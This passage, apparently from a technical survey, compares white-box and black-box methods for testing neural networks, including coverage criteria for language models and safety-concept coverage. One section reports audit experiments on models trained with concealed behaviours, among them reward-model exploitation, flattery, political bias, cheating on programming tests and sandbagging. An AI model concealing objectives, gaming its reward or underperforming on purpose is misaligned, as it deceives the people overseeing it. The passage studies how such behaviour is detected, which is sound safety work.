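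DuFP's advantage over DeepGini is small on ordinary and corrupted inputs but larger on adversarial ones. On three of the image datasets, DeepGini did no better than chance when half the images were adversarial, scoring between 49.6% and 51.6%, while DuFP scored between 55.6% and 66.8%. Activations therefore help find some confident errors that output confidence misses. Neuron coverage did best on the adversarial SVHN images, with 69.4%, but it scored about the same on the ordinary SVHN images, so it ranked first because the confidence scores had become worse, not because it had become better at finding failures.

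Feng and colleagues had reported a nearly perfect score for DeepGini on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, and Weiss and Tonella had argued that adversarial images give confidence scores an unfair advantage. The difference may come from the attacks. If an attack stops as soon as the network's answer changes, DeepGini easily detects the resulting image because the network is still nearly as confident in the correct class as in the wrong one. If the attack continues, the network can become confident in the wrong answer.

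The low scores for surprise in the table also need a caveat, because Li and colleagues tested it only as a coverage measure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked inputs by surprise directly in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, using 14 combinations of dataset and network. They measured the area under the curve of failures found, as a share of the best possible area. DeepGini averaged 0.883 and the distance version of surprise averaged 0.878, with surprise ahead in six of the 14 cases. The gap is much smaller than in Weiss and Tonella's experiments. One possible reason is that the networks were more accurate (89% and 96% for CIFAR-10, against about 69% in the earlier study). The choice of layer may also have mattered.

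Liu and colleagues' own method, NCIP, instead uses copies of the network saved during training. It runs each input through up to 30 of them and measures how much their confidences differ from the final network's. If an early copy gives (0.6, 0.4) and the final network gives (0.9, 0.1), the difference is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. NCIP averages these differences and combines the result with the final network's margin. It averaged 0.909 and beat DeepGini in 13 of the 14 cases. On adversarial images it also ranked the whole set better (0.937 against 0.895), but the two were almost equal among the first 500 images (0.962 and 0.964), so the saved copies would not have helped a tester who could label only 500 images.

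All this applies only if the tester can see confidences. Some services return only a label, and a network that predicts a steering angle has no class confidences. *TopoMap* (2025) notes that DeepGini and similar scores work only for classifiers, and describes an alternative that uses input features alone. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with some neurons randomly switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. It works for steering angles, but the tester must be able to alter the network while it runs. The likelihood version of surprise also works for steering angles, given access to activations and training data. Internal access is therefore most useful where confidences are missing or misleading. Where they are available and fairly reliable, DuFP adds little. It also requires labelled training data and takes between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per dataset, while DeepGini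 takes less than a tenth of a second.

### Grouping failures by cause

Once people have labelled the selected inputs, engineers need to work out what caused the failures. One group of researchers built both a white-box and a black-box tool for this. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) describes the white-box tool, which groups failing images that depend on the same neurons.

1. For each failing image, start from the network's output and divide the credit for it among the neurons in the layer before, then the layer before that, and so on. This gives every neuron a relevance score, and the scores for one layer form a heatmap.
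2. Measure the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failing images, and merge the closest images into clusters.
3. Repeat this for each layer and keep the layer whose clusters are tightest, a rule that *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) sets out.

An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster. If a network that detects where a driver is looking fails on a cluster of images that all show a closed eye, the cause is fairly clear.

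*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, a black-box tool that uses features from VGG-16 in place of HUDD's heatmaps. The researchers designed it for companies that buy finished networks and cannot modify them. HUDD needs a suitable relevance formula for every type of layer, and comparing heatmaps took so long that the researchers ran HUDD only once per network, whereas they ran SAFE ten times on most networks.

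| Task | Clusters found by HUDD | Clusters found by SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 | 25 |
| Open or closed eyes | 14 | 26 |
| Head position | 17 | 24 |
| Facial landmarks | 71 | 64 |
| Eyeglasses | 14 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 20 | 9 |

More clusters do not necessarily mean more causes, since a tool can split one cause across several clusters or merge several causes into one cluster. SAFE's two clusters for eyeglasses, for example, may only separate images where the network missed glasses from images where it detected glasses that were not there.

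For the first four tasks the images came from simulators, so the researchers could check whether the images in a cluster had something in common, such as the angle of the head. They counted the clusters in which at least one such property varied at least 90% less than among all the failures. For open or closed eyes, 100% of SAFE's clusters met this threshold, compared with 29% of HUDD's. The gap was much smaller for gaze direction (100% against 93%), head position (90% against 82%) and facial landmarks (90% against 85%). SAFE's clusters for open or closed eyes had only about 15 images each, and small clusters tend to be more uniform, as Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge.

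Both tools also help with retraining by picking new unlabelled images that resemble the clusters. Engineers label these images, and the network trains on them together with the original data. Fahmy and colleagues report that this improved accuracy more than existing methods did. Attaoui and colleagues report that SAFE improved accuracy by up to 35% over the original networks and did better than HUDD overall.

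SAFE's success shows that engineers can group failures usefully without access to the network's internals. It is weaker evidence that VGG-16 features are better than heatmaps, because the tools also use different clustering methods. HUDD merges the closest images step by step, while SAFE groups images that form dense regions of any shape. Running SAFE's clustering on HUDD's heatmaps would show how much of the difference in results comes from the features.

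## Coverage and other internal evidence in language models

Most experiments on coverage used image classifiers. Language models process a sequence of words instead of a single picture, and they usually have far more neurons. Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on language models and included a control that most image studies lacked. Other researchers have since measured coverage over concepts instead of neurons, or used a model's internals to look for behaviour that someone had deliberately hidden in it.

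### Neurons and tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which adds information from other tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each list separately.

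Ren and colleagues count outputs from both the attention layer and the feed-forward layer as neurons. In the attention layer, they count the combined results before and after a final multiplication by weights. In the feed-forward layer, they count the intermediate and final outputs. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which the attention layer uses to compute what each token draws from the others. By this definition, BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million weights, has about 65,000 neurons, and the 2023 version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights has about 750,000.

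A neuron has a separate activation for every token, so a sentence of 20 tokens gives 20 activations per neuron. Ren and colleagues averaged them, much as testers of image networks average a neuron's responses over different parts of a picture. Averaging reduces noise and the computation needed to measure coverage, but it can hide a brief, strong response. If a neuron outputs 6 on one token and 0 on the other 19, its average is 0.3, the same as that of a neuron that outputs 0.3 on every token. With a threshold of 0.5, neither counts as covered, although the first responded strongly to one token. Positive and negative activations can also cancel out in the average.

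This could matter for finding faults, since a single word can change a model's answer. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that the most reliable signs of a concept in a transformer are among the very highest activations, and averaging dilutes these. A tester could use each neuron's highest activation instead, but coverage would then probably saturate sooner, because a long text gives each neuron many chances to cross the threshold. Ren and colleagues leave the choice of tokens to future work.

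### Criteria that become too costly

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, examined which criteria are still practical for models of this size. Storing the internal activations for 8,000 queries, equivalent to only 0.0002% of the model's training data, took 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per query. Zhou and colleagues therefore ruled out every criterion that needs the training data, including k-multisection, boundary, strong activation and surprise coverage. They also ruled out causality-aware coverage, which took hundreds of times as long as neuron coverage. They kept neuron coverage, both top-k criteria, a criterion that clusters activations, and NLC without its training data.

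Storage is less of a problem for criteria based on ranges, because a program needs to keep only the lowest and highest activation seen so far for each neuron. The main obstacle is the time it takes to run all the training text through the model. Ren and colleagues included these criteria, but they had fine-tuned their models for particular tasks, with between about 25,000 and 4.5 million training examples each. A neuron's range on one task's data may be much narrower than its range on the model's original training data.

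The resources needed for criteria that combine neurons grow faster than the model. NLC needs a table of covariances for every layer. For LLaMA, these tables hold about 5.5 billion numbers, or 22 gigabytes at four bytes each, while neuron coverage needs 750,000 yes-or-no records. Ren and colleagues rejected criteria that count combinations or paths of neurons because the computation they need grows exponentially. They made causality-aware coverage feasible by checking only three layers.

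### Errors compared with harmless changes

Adding misclassified inputs to a test set usually raises coverage, but so does adding almost any new input. Ren and colleagues separated the two effects with three sets of texts:

- 5,000 ordinary texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class.
- 5,000 altered copies that the model still classified correctly.
- 5,000 altered copies that it now misclassified.

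Both sets of copies contained altered characters or words. In one example, a model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" left its answer correct, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. If coverage responds to errors, the misclassified copies should raise it more than the correctly classified ones.

The table shows how much each set of copies added to the coverage of the ordinary texts. The first number in each cell is for copies with harmless changes, and the second is for copies with errors. Decoder-only models, such as LLaMA, generate text one token at a time. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text at once, and encoder-decoder models, such as T5, combine the two designs.

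| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 / 0.041 | 0.024 / 0.026 | 0.028 / 0.030 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.028 / 0.029 | 0.042 / 0.044 |
| Boundary | 0.216 / 0.221 | 0.193 / 0.198 | 0.208 / 0.199 |
| Strong activation | 0.218 / 0.226 | 0.194 / 0.201 | 0.206 / 0.209 |
| NLC | −0.019 / −0.013 | −0.007 / −0.013 | −0.033 / −0.028 |
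| NLC, updated only when it rises | 0.025 / 0.018 | 0.016 / 0.014 | 0.005 / 0.012 |
| Causality-aware | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.005 / 0.006 |

Boundary coverage of the decoder-only models rose by 0.221 with errors and by 0.216, or 98% as much, with harmless changes. Without the harmless changes as a control, the rise of 22 percentage points would have looked like strong evidence that coverage detects errors.

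Across all criteria and settings, errors added an average of about 0.3 percentage points of coverage. The paper gives this figure as both 0.28% and 0.32%, and its averages for the three designs work out at about 0.23 points. The difference is small but probably real for most criteria, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage had room to rise. Six of the other ten comparisons involved the two versions of NLC.

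Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 is an exception. In decoder-only models, it rose by 0.041 with errors, about twice the 0.019 for harmless changes. Encoder-only and encoder-decoder models did not show this gap. One possible reason is saturation, since ordinary texts already covered 83% of BERT's neurons and 70% of T5's at this threshold, but only 37% of LLaMA's. In decoder-only models, causality-aware coverage also responded several times as strongly to errors as to harmless changes, although the amounts are tiny. Averaging over all criteria hides such cases because the measures have very different scales.

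The control may also slightly favour coverage. An attack keeps searching until the model's answer changes, so it may alter more of a text than the harmless changes do. If so, part of the remaining 0.3 points comes from the larger changes rather than from the errors.

### Variety and balance

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues repeated Yuan, Pang and Wang's ranking test on text, using the 5,000 ordinary texts and two sets of altered copies made from a small subset of them. They expected coverage to be highest for the ordinary texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies. This order held in 44 of 55 cases, compared with about one in six expected by chance. For example, boundary coverage of LLaMA was 45% for the ordinary texts, 36% for the larger set of copies and 26% for the smaller one.

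The test had supported NLC on images, but on text NLC and its modified version passed in only 4 of 10 cases. K-multisection coverage, which had failed the test on one image network, passed in 14 of 15 cases on text. The difference may come from the alterations, since random noise slightly changes every pixel of an image while a typo leaves most of a text unchanged. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues' objection to the assumed ranking still applies.

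Ren and colleagues also varied the balance between classes. They compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. Boundary coverage of LLaMA was 31%, 33% and 45%, so adding texts from a second class raised it far more than adding texts from the same class. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 rose in the same order, but the scores of 95.8%, 96.2% and 96.6% are too close together to be of much use. Neuron coverage had also saturated in the experiment with missing digits.

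A tester with labels can count the classes directly, so the balance result matters mainly for unlabelled text. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a balanced sample for labelling. They did not compare coverage with a black-box measure of variety, so their experiments do not show that a tester needs activations to choose such a sample.

### Coverage as a guide for altering text

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer started from 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The guided versions kept a correctly classified text for further changes if it raised coverage. Each version generated 10,000 texts.

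| Guidance | Texts that changed the model's answer | Reported time for the guided version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Using all three criteria raised the share of texts that changed the answer from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. Neuron coverage alone added 0.15 points. On translation and summarisation, guidance with all three criteria lowered a standard quality score by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% without guidance, but it took more than two hours.

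Part of the gain may not come from coverage. The unguided version altered only the original texts, whereas the guided versions could alter a text more than once. Several changes are more likely than one to alter the model's answer, and also more likely to alter the correct answer. A fairer control would return randomly chosen altered texts to the queue for further alteration.

The comparison also gives both searches the same number of texts, but not the same amount of time. At a success rate of 15.89%, unguided search would need about 2,870 more texts to find the missing 456. If the 265 seconds are all extra time, unguided search would catch up if it took less than 0.09 seconds to generate and run each text. Small models can usually do this easily, although repeated random changes might eventually produce many duplicates.

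Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 110 million and 7 billion weights. All of these models are small and old compared with the leading ones of late 2026, and most of the tests used classification tasks with known labels. The results may not apply to a large assistant that writes long answers and uses tools.

### Coverage of safety concepts

Most of a language model's neurons have little to do with any particular risk, so counting all of them may obscure the ones that matter. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited coverage to activity related to harmful requests and tested three chat models with about 7 billion weights each.

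Their method starts with 100 harmful prompts. It records the model's activations in the middle layers and uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which these activations vary most. Each direction stands for a "safety concept". The score of a new prompt x on direction j is

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's list of activations, μ is the average for the 100 harmful prompts and v_j is the direction. With only two neurons, an average of (1, 1), a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a new prompt at (5, 5), the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. In the simplest of their six criteria, a direction counts as covered if at least one prompt scores above 5.

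Wei and colleagues then added different kinds of prompt to a set of harmful requests and compared their six criteria with five neuron-level ones, including neuron coverage and NLC. The table shows the average change for the three models on one collection of prompts.

| Prompts added | Concept coverage | Neuron-level coverage |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Rephrased copies of the existing requests | +1.7% | +7.8% |
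| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Harmful requests that got past the model's safeguards | +7.7% | +9.6% |

Adding harmless prompts raised neuron-level coverage the most but barely changed concept coverage. The neuron-level result is reasonable for a general measure of variety, since everyday requests differ from harmful ones, but it would mislead a tester who wanted to know how thoroughly a set of prompts tests the model's safeguards.

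It is less clear that concept coverage detects failures. Successful attacks raised it by 7.7%, modestly more than the 5.8% for other harmful requests. On a second collection, successful attacks raised concept coverage by 17.9% and neuron-level coverage by 12.9%. Prompts that get past a model's safeguards may also be more unusual than those that fail, so a control like Ren and colleagues' would help here too, using equally unusual prompts that the model still refuses.

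The method also depends on the 100 prompts that define the concepts. If none of them are requests about fraud, the 64 directions may not reflect that risk, and a test set could score well without including any test for it. Some of the old problems with thresholds also remain. In one model, the original requests already covered 99% of the directions, so the score on the simplest criterion could hardly rise.

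Zhou and colleagues had found earlier that a model's activations separate ordinary requests, refused requests and successful attacks, especially in its last block. They used coverage patterns to distinguish normal queries from attacks with an average accuracy of 93.6%. This shows that activations contain useful information about safety. But detecting known attacks is different from measuring coverage, which should help testers identify what they have not yet tried.

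### Coverage of interpretable features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. The features are often easier to interpret than neurons, and another language model can give each one a short label. A tester can therefore use the labels of features that no test activates to see what is missing from a test set.

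In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used such features to examine benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each question, added up these averages across the benchmark, and divided each feature's total by the mean total for all features. A score of 1 means a feature is as active as the average feature, and a score near 0 means the benchmark hardly activates it.

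Bohacek and colleagues applied this method to ten benchmarks and a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Together, the benchmarks missed 314 features, or about 1%. Several of these concerned the assistant's conduct, such as explaining why it needs more information. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the features, but many of those were irrelevant to the benchmark's purpose, as football would be to a mathematics test. The researchers therefore used another language model to identify which missing features each benchmark ought to include, so their list of gaps depends on that model's classifications as well as on activations.

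They also estimated how well the model performs on each feature by averaging its scores on the questions, weighted by how active the feature is on each question. For example, if a feature has an activation of 3 on a question the model answers correctly and 1 on a question it gets wrong, the feature's score is 3/4. Low-scoring features included those for politely declining inappropriate requests, expressions of time, and palindromes.

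Such a score can help an engineer find a fault because it groups failures under a readable label. But a feature may score badly only because it appears in difficult questions, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. They also count matches with known weaknesses as support for the method, but some matches would probably occur by chance among tens of thousands of features.

The method may not need the tested model's own internals. When Bohacek and colleagues used features from Gemma 2, a smaller model, to analyse Llama, they found similar themes, though not the same individual features. Used this way, the method is black-box with respect to Llama. The tested model's own features should be more precise, but an analysis based on them cannot reveal that the benchmark leaves out a concept if the model has no internal representation of it.

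*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses feature coverage to find benchmarks with many redundant questions. It counts the distinct features active on the last token of each question, then measures how quickly the total grows as it adds questions at random. If the total soon levels off, most questions activate the same features. A small random sample should then rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark.

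The researchers checked this with 26 versions of a model and 17 benchmarks. The redundancy score had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how well small samples preserved the ranking. Benchmark size may explain some of this correlation, because both measures tend to be higher when a benchmark has more questions. But it cannot explain all of it, since one benchmark with 26,529 questions had fairly low redundancy, and one with 1,319 questions had higher redundancy than another with 3,000.

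*Qwen-Scope* also compares the features that different benchmarks activate. A set of competition mathematics problems activated 63% of the features that a set of school-level problems did, while the school-level set activated only 10% of the features that the competition set did. The paper suggests that developers who use the harder set can drop the easier one. This may be sensible for ranking models, but it is riskier for finding faults, because a model could still make mistakes on the easier problems that the harder ones do not reveal.

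### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditors can also use a model's internals without measuring coverage. To test whether this helps, researchers train a model to behave badly in a specific way, then ask auditors to find the behavior without being told what it is. These experiments have a clear oracle because the researchers know which behavior they trained into the model.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. The result is therefore only weak evidence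 that access to weights or activations helps auditors.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, using two training methods to instil each behaviour and two to conceal it, which gave 56 models. The behaviours included flattering the user and slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

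The agent could always chat with the model. In most runs it also had one extra tool. Some extra tools were black-box:

- Prefilling, where the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it.
- User sampling, where the model writes what the user might say next.
- Text completion, where the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They also included the logit lens, which turns activations from the middle of the model into predicted words. Two steering tools added a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards honesty or towards revealing its behaviour.

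| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one basic black-box tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the automated versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the agent. This raised the success rate by about 17 to 23 percentage points without any additional access. The agent had made little use of the basic tools. For example, it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

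The usefulness of white-box tools depended on the model's training. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker concealment training. The five tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had received the same concealment training but had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

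In one case, some models criticised proposals to regulate AI. Among the easiest models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features related to AI policy, and in 14 with activation oracles. Automated prefilling and text completion, which don't use activations, each succeeded in 15. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped, but automated user sampling found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

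Despite these results, the activations may have contained the necessary information. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to work out what they implied. Steering models towards honesty produced false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating.

The comparison may also understate what white-box tools can do. The tools that read activations used 50 general prompts, while the best black-box tools generated new prompts in response to the agent's hints. A white-box tool with the same kind of automation might do better. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, might also make better use of the evidence. However, Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces in a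 model's activations. Real faults that develop gradually during training could be harder to find with white-box tools.

### How much access auditors need

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors should have white-box access, because auditors who can only query a model may miss serious problems. With weights and gradients, auditors can search for failures more effectively, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. They also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Their argument does not depend on neuron coverage, and none of the 13 sets of tools in *AuditBench* included it.

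An auditor with access to a model's weights can also run every black-box test, so she should be able to find at least as much as an auditor without that access. In practice she may find less if her time is limited and the extra tools distract her, as happened with the models that had received the stronger concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues' results therefore suggest that access helps little without good tools, and that better black-box tools may be the easier improvement for now.

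This reply is limited because prefilling and text completion require control over the exact text that enters the model, which many public chat services do not allow. An auditor who wants to use the best black-box tools may therefore still need to ask the developer for more than ordinary chat access. *AuditBench* also did not test retraining, one of the main uses of weights that Casper and colleagues had in mind.

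Black-box evidence is weakest when a model deliberately performs badly on a test to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging, because its outputs are then misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify such models. This supports the claim that black-box audits can fail, but it does not show that white-box methods reliably succeed.

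Developers' main objection to white-box access is the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues replied that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce this risk, for example by letting auditors work with a model without taking a copy away. The acceptable risk depends on how much the access helps, which probably varies with the problem. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, samples of the training data seem to have mattered most, and a developer could share those without releasing the weights.

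Casper and colleagues also asked auditors to state what access they had, because a clean result means little otherwise. Suppose half of a group of models have a hidden behaviour and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 35.5% of the hidden behaviours, as the agent did with chat alone, a model that passes still has a 39% chance of having one. With the best black-box tool, which found 58%, that chance falls to 30%.

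## Whether the two kinds of testing find different faults

A weak method can still be worth adding to a strong one if it finds faults that the strong one misses. Suppose black-box tests find most of a network's faults but none that involve unusual camera angles. A white-box method that found only those few faults would have a much lower total, but an engineer would still want to use it. Most of the experiments so far compared totals, so they don't show whether a tester should use both.

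### Counting the overlap

To measure how much the faults found by the two methods overlap, a tester runs both on the same network with the same budget and clusters all the failures together into faults. Clusters made separately for each method would be hard to match up. The tester then counts the faults that both methods found and those that only one found.

In an invented example, 500 black-box tests find 40 faults. Another 500 white-box tests find 25, of which 10 are new.

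| | Found by white-box tests | Missed by white-box tests |
|---|---|---|
| Found by black-box tests | 15 | 25 |
| Missed by black-box tests | 10 | Unknown |

Together the two sets find 50 faults, but they use 1,000 tests. If the tester can run only 500, she has to drop some black-box tests to make room for white-box ones. Suppose a suite with 250 of each finds 38 faults. Some of these are faults that the black-box suite missed, but the mixed suite finds fewer in total.

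With a budget of 1,000 tests, the 50 faults the mixture finds should be compared with the number 1,000 black-box tests would find. If the second 500 black-box tests mostly repeat known faults and add only 6, the total is 46 and the mixture is better. If they add 15, the total is 55 and black-box testing alone is better. A mixture therefore becomes more attractive once further black-box tests find mostly known faults.

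The 10 new faults may also have little to do with coverage, because two runs of the same method with different random choices usually find some different faults. A second black-box run would show how many new faults to expect from repetition alone.

Generated tests make it harder to cluster failures by fault. *GIST* (2023), which studies how to reuse generated test sets on other networks, clusters the failures from several generators into types of fault. It points out that two generators can turn the same starting image into failures of different types. Retraining on one failure may then also affect the other, which makes it hard to check that the clusters are separate faults.

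### Evidence on the overlap

No published study seems to have counted the faults that neuron coverage finds and a strong black-box method misses. We can infer very little about that number from each method's total. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiments with DeepGD, a black-box method that combines output confidence with image diversity, one CIFAR-10 network had 187 known faults. With 500 images, DeepGD found about 131 of them and neuron coverage found about 64. Neuron coverage could have found anywhere from none to all of the roughly 56 faults that DeepGD missed. But random selection found about 62 faults, so it might have found just as many of the ones DeepGD missed.

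The clearest published result on overlap compares different ways of altering images. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that its test generator and methods that alter pixels found entirely separate faults. Networks trained to resist pixel changes did much better on the pixel-altered tests than on the generator's tests, so the training had largely left the other weakness in place. This check is useful because it does not depend on clustering. A similar experiment could retrain a network on failures from black-box tests, then see whether it still fails on those from coverage-guided tests.

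*DeepHyperion* (2021) comes closer to comparing black-box and coverage-guided testing. Its tool places handwritten digits on a map whose axes are visible features, such as brightness and slant, and searches for failures in as many cells as possible. For every pair of features, it found more than 100 distinct failures, more than the coverage-guided tool DLFuzz found, and its failures were more spread out. A map like this would make it easy to count the cells where both tools found failures. However, scoring the tools by the map favours DeepHyperion, because its search is designed to fill the map.

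Some papers describe the two kinds of testing as complementary without having counted the overlap:

- Aghababaeyan and colleagues call their work on diversity "orthogonal" to research on coverage. They measured how strongly the scores correlate with each other and with the number of faults.
- *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) argues that surprise suits networks that still need training, while output uncertainty suits well-trained ones. Its experiments measured how strongly such scores correlate with misclassification.
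- Kim and colleagues write that latent-space coverage complements white-box criteria because it reflects the variety of the inputs. The experiments by Dola and colleagues that introduced the measure compared how the scores responded to new images, not which faults each method found.

A low correlation between two scores shows that they rank test sets differently, but the sets they rank highest may still reveal the same faults. Nor is it evidence that those sets reveal any faults, since a random score would also be uncorrelated with diversity.

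### Experiments with hybrids

Combining two signals often helps a little. DeepGD found about three percentage points more faults than ranking by the highest confidence with a budget of 100 images, and about two points more with a budget of 500. But both of its signals are black-box, so this result is not evidence that adding coverage helps.

DuFP combines two white-box signals, ambiguity between classes and distance from the training data. When Li and colleagues varied the weight of each signal, a mixture usually ranked failures better than either signal alone. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, though, their tuning procedure gave ambiguity 99% of the weight. Li and colleagues counted failures, so their experiment shows that the signals identify different failing inputs. Those inputs may share the same faults.

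*FAST* (2024) tries to find more of the errors a network makes with high confidence by using the network's internal features to correct its confidence scores. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it ranked failures better than plain DeepGini in only 4 of 18 cases, each time by less than 0.6 points. It was also far slower, taking between seven seconds and an hour and a half per dataset. One of FAST's inventors also worked on this comparison, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the result.

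Mixing several coverage criteria looks less promising. Vekariya and colleagues found that fuzzing guided by one criterion also raised coverage under the others, often to about the same level as targeting them directly. A tester who already uses one criterion would therefore probably gain little from adding a second.

The broadest comparison is more favourable to white-box methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 ways to select 50 to 200 inputs for labelling. They used 22 classification settings, which covered digits, film reviews and Android apps, and eight settings that involved predicting a car's steering angle. They clustered the failures to estimate the number of faults. The table gives averages calculated from their results, excluding one malware setting for which they list more clusters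 than failures, which is impossible.

| Method | Fault clusters, classification | Fault clusters, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Geometric diversity | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Neuron coverage | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| DeepReduce | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| DeepGini | 7.0 | Not applicable |
| Surprise, distance version | 9.9 | Not applicable |

DeepReduce is a hybrid method that selects tests to preserve the neuron coverage of the full collection and match its distribution of outputs. It was designed to estimate accuracy, and it found about as many faults as random selection in classification and fewer in steering.

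Neuron coverage did worse than random selection in classification but much better in steering, where it also found an average of 66 failures, compared with 38 for random selection. The steering result is probably the best for neuron coverage in any comparison with black-box selection. However, seven of the eight steering settings used only one collection of driving images, either original or altered, and the eighth added images from a second collection. The comparison also left out latent-space coverage, which had beaten neuron coverage on steering in Byun and colleagues' experiments. Images that activate many neurons may simply show busier or brighter scenes, which a black-box method could also find.

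Surprise performed unexpectedly well. On ordinary film reviews, an average of 119 of the 125 reviews it chose caused failures, although the network classified 88% of all reviews correctly. A review has only two possible labels, so reversing the network's answers on the chosen reviews would have corrected 95% of them. Either a mistake that let the correct labels influence the score or a very informative choice of layer could produce this result. It needs independent confirmation because surprise found fewer failures or faults than confidence did in the DeepGD experiments and in those by Weiss and Tonella.

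### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of whether coverage adds anything would need to meet several conditions.

- The black-box method should be a strong one. For classifiers, ranking by the highest confidence is enough, since Weiss and Tonella found no significant differences among the simple confidence scores. For steering, latent-space coverage would be a better rival than random selection.
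- The budgets should be equal and include the cost of measuring coverage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, selection by k-multisection coverage took about an hour per dataset, compared with 52 seconds for DeepGini. A black-box tester could use the difference to generate or run more tests. The test sets should also be the same size, because *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* found that older criteria respond more to the number of inputs than to their variety.
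- The inputs should be valid. *TEASMA* (2023), which proposes a way to judge test sets, notes that neuron coverage cannot distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. Black-box tools have the same problem. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), SINVAD scored 100% for detecting defects on CIFAR-10, but some of its images were completely black.
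- The comparison should count distinct faults. On the film reviews, surprise found 119 failures in 2.5 clusters on average. DAT, a method that mixes uncertain inputs with random ones, found 31 failures in 7.5 clusters. The features used for clustering should also be unrelated to those that either method uses to choose tests.
- A control group should contain equally unusual inputs that nobody chose for their coverage. Otherwise coverage may get credit for novelty alone, as it would have done in Ren and colleagues' experiments without the harmless typos.

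*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* compares guided and random search in a way that meets several of these conditions, and it reports clusters of similar failures as well as raw counts. The same comparison would be a good test of coverage if neuron coverage replaced the five guiding signals and a search guided by confidence replaced the random one.

### What to do at each level of access

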